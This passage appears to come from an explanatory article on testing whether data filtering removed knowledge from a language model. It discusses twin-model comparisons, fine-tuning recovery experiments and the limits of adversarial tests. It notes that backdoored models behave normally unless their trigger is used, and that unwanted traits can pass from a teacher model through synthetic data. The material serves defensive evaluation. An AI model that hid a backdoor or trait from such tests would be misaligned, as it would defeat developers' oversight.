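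The comparison with a twin is the most informative of these and the most expensive. Without it, a low score could mean that the filter worked, that the model is too weak to have learned the subject anyway, or that the test is bad. A developer who can't afford a second full-sized model could train a smaller pair, but would have to assume that the effect of filtering carries over to the full-sized model.

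Fine-tuning tests also need a comparison model, for the same reason. Shilov and colleagues trained one model on Wikipedia without its biology articles, and another without its articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment. The first needed 85 million tokens of biology text to catch up with the unfiltered model, and the second needed 92 million. A model that had learned biology and then gone through a standard unlearning procedure needed only 13 million. The gap between the filtered and unlearned models is evidence that the filtered models really lacked the knowledge, which a low exam score alone cannot show.

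None of these tests can establish that the model lacks the property, because a stronger attack might still bring it out. O'Brien and colleagues say their own attacks give only a lower limit on how badly a model can behave. Backdoors are the hardest case for such tests, because a model with a backdoor behaves normally on nearly every prompt and a tester who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to use it. Checking the data may reveal a backdoor that these tests miss, since the planted documents have to be somewhere in the corpus and, in at least the simple cases, contain the trigger.

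Reading the data and questioning the student model may not be enough to detect traits that pass from one model to another. The developer can also record which model wrote each synthetic dataset, what instructions it had at the time, and whether it shares a starting point with the model she is training. She can then test the teacher model for unwanted traits, which are likely to be easier to see there than in the numbers it generated.
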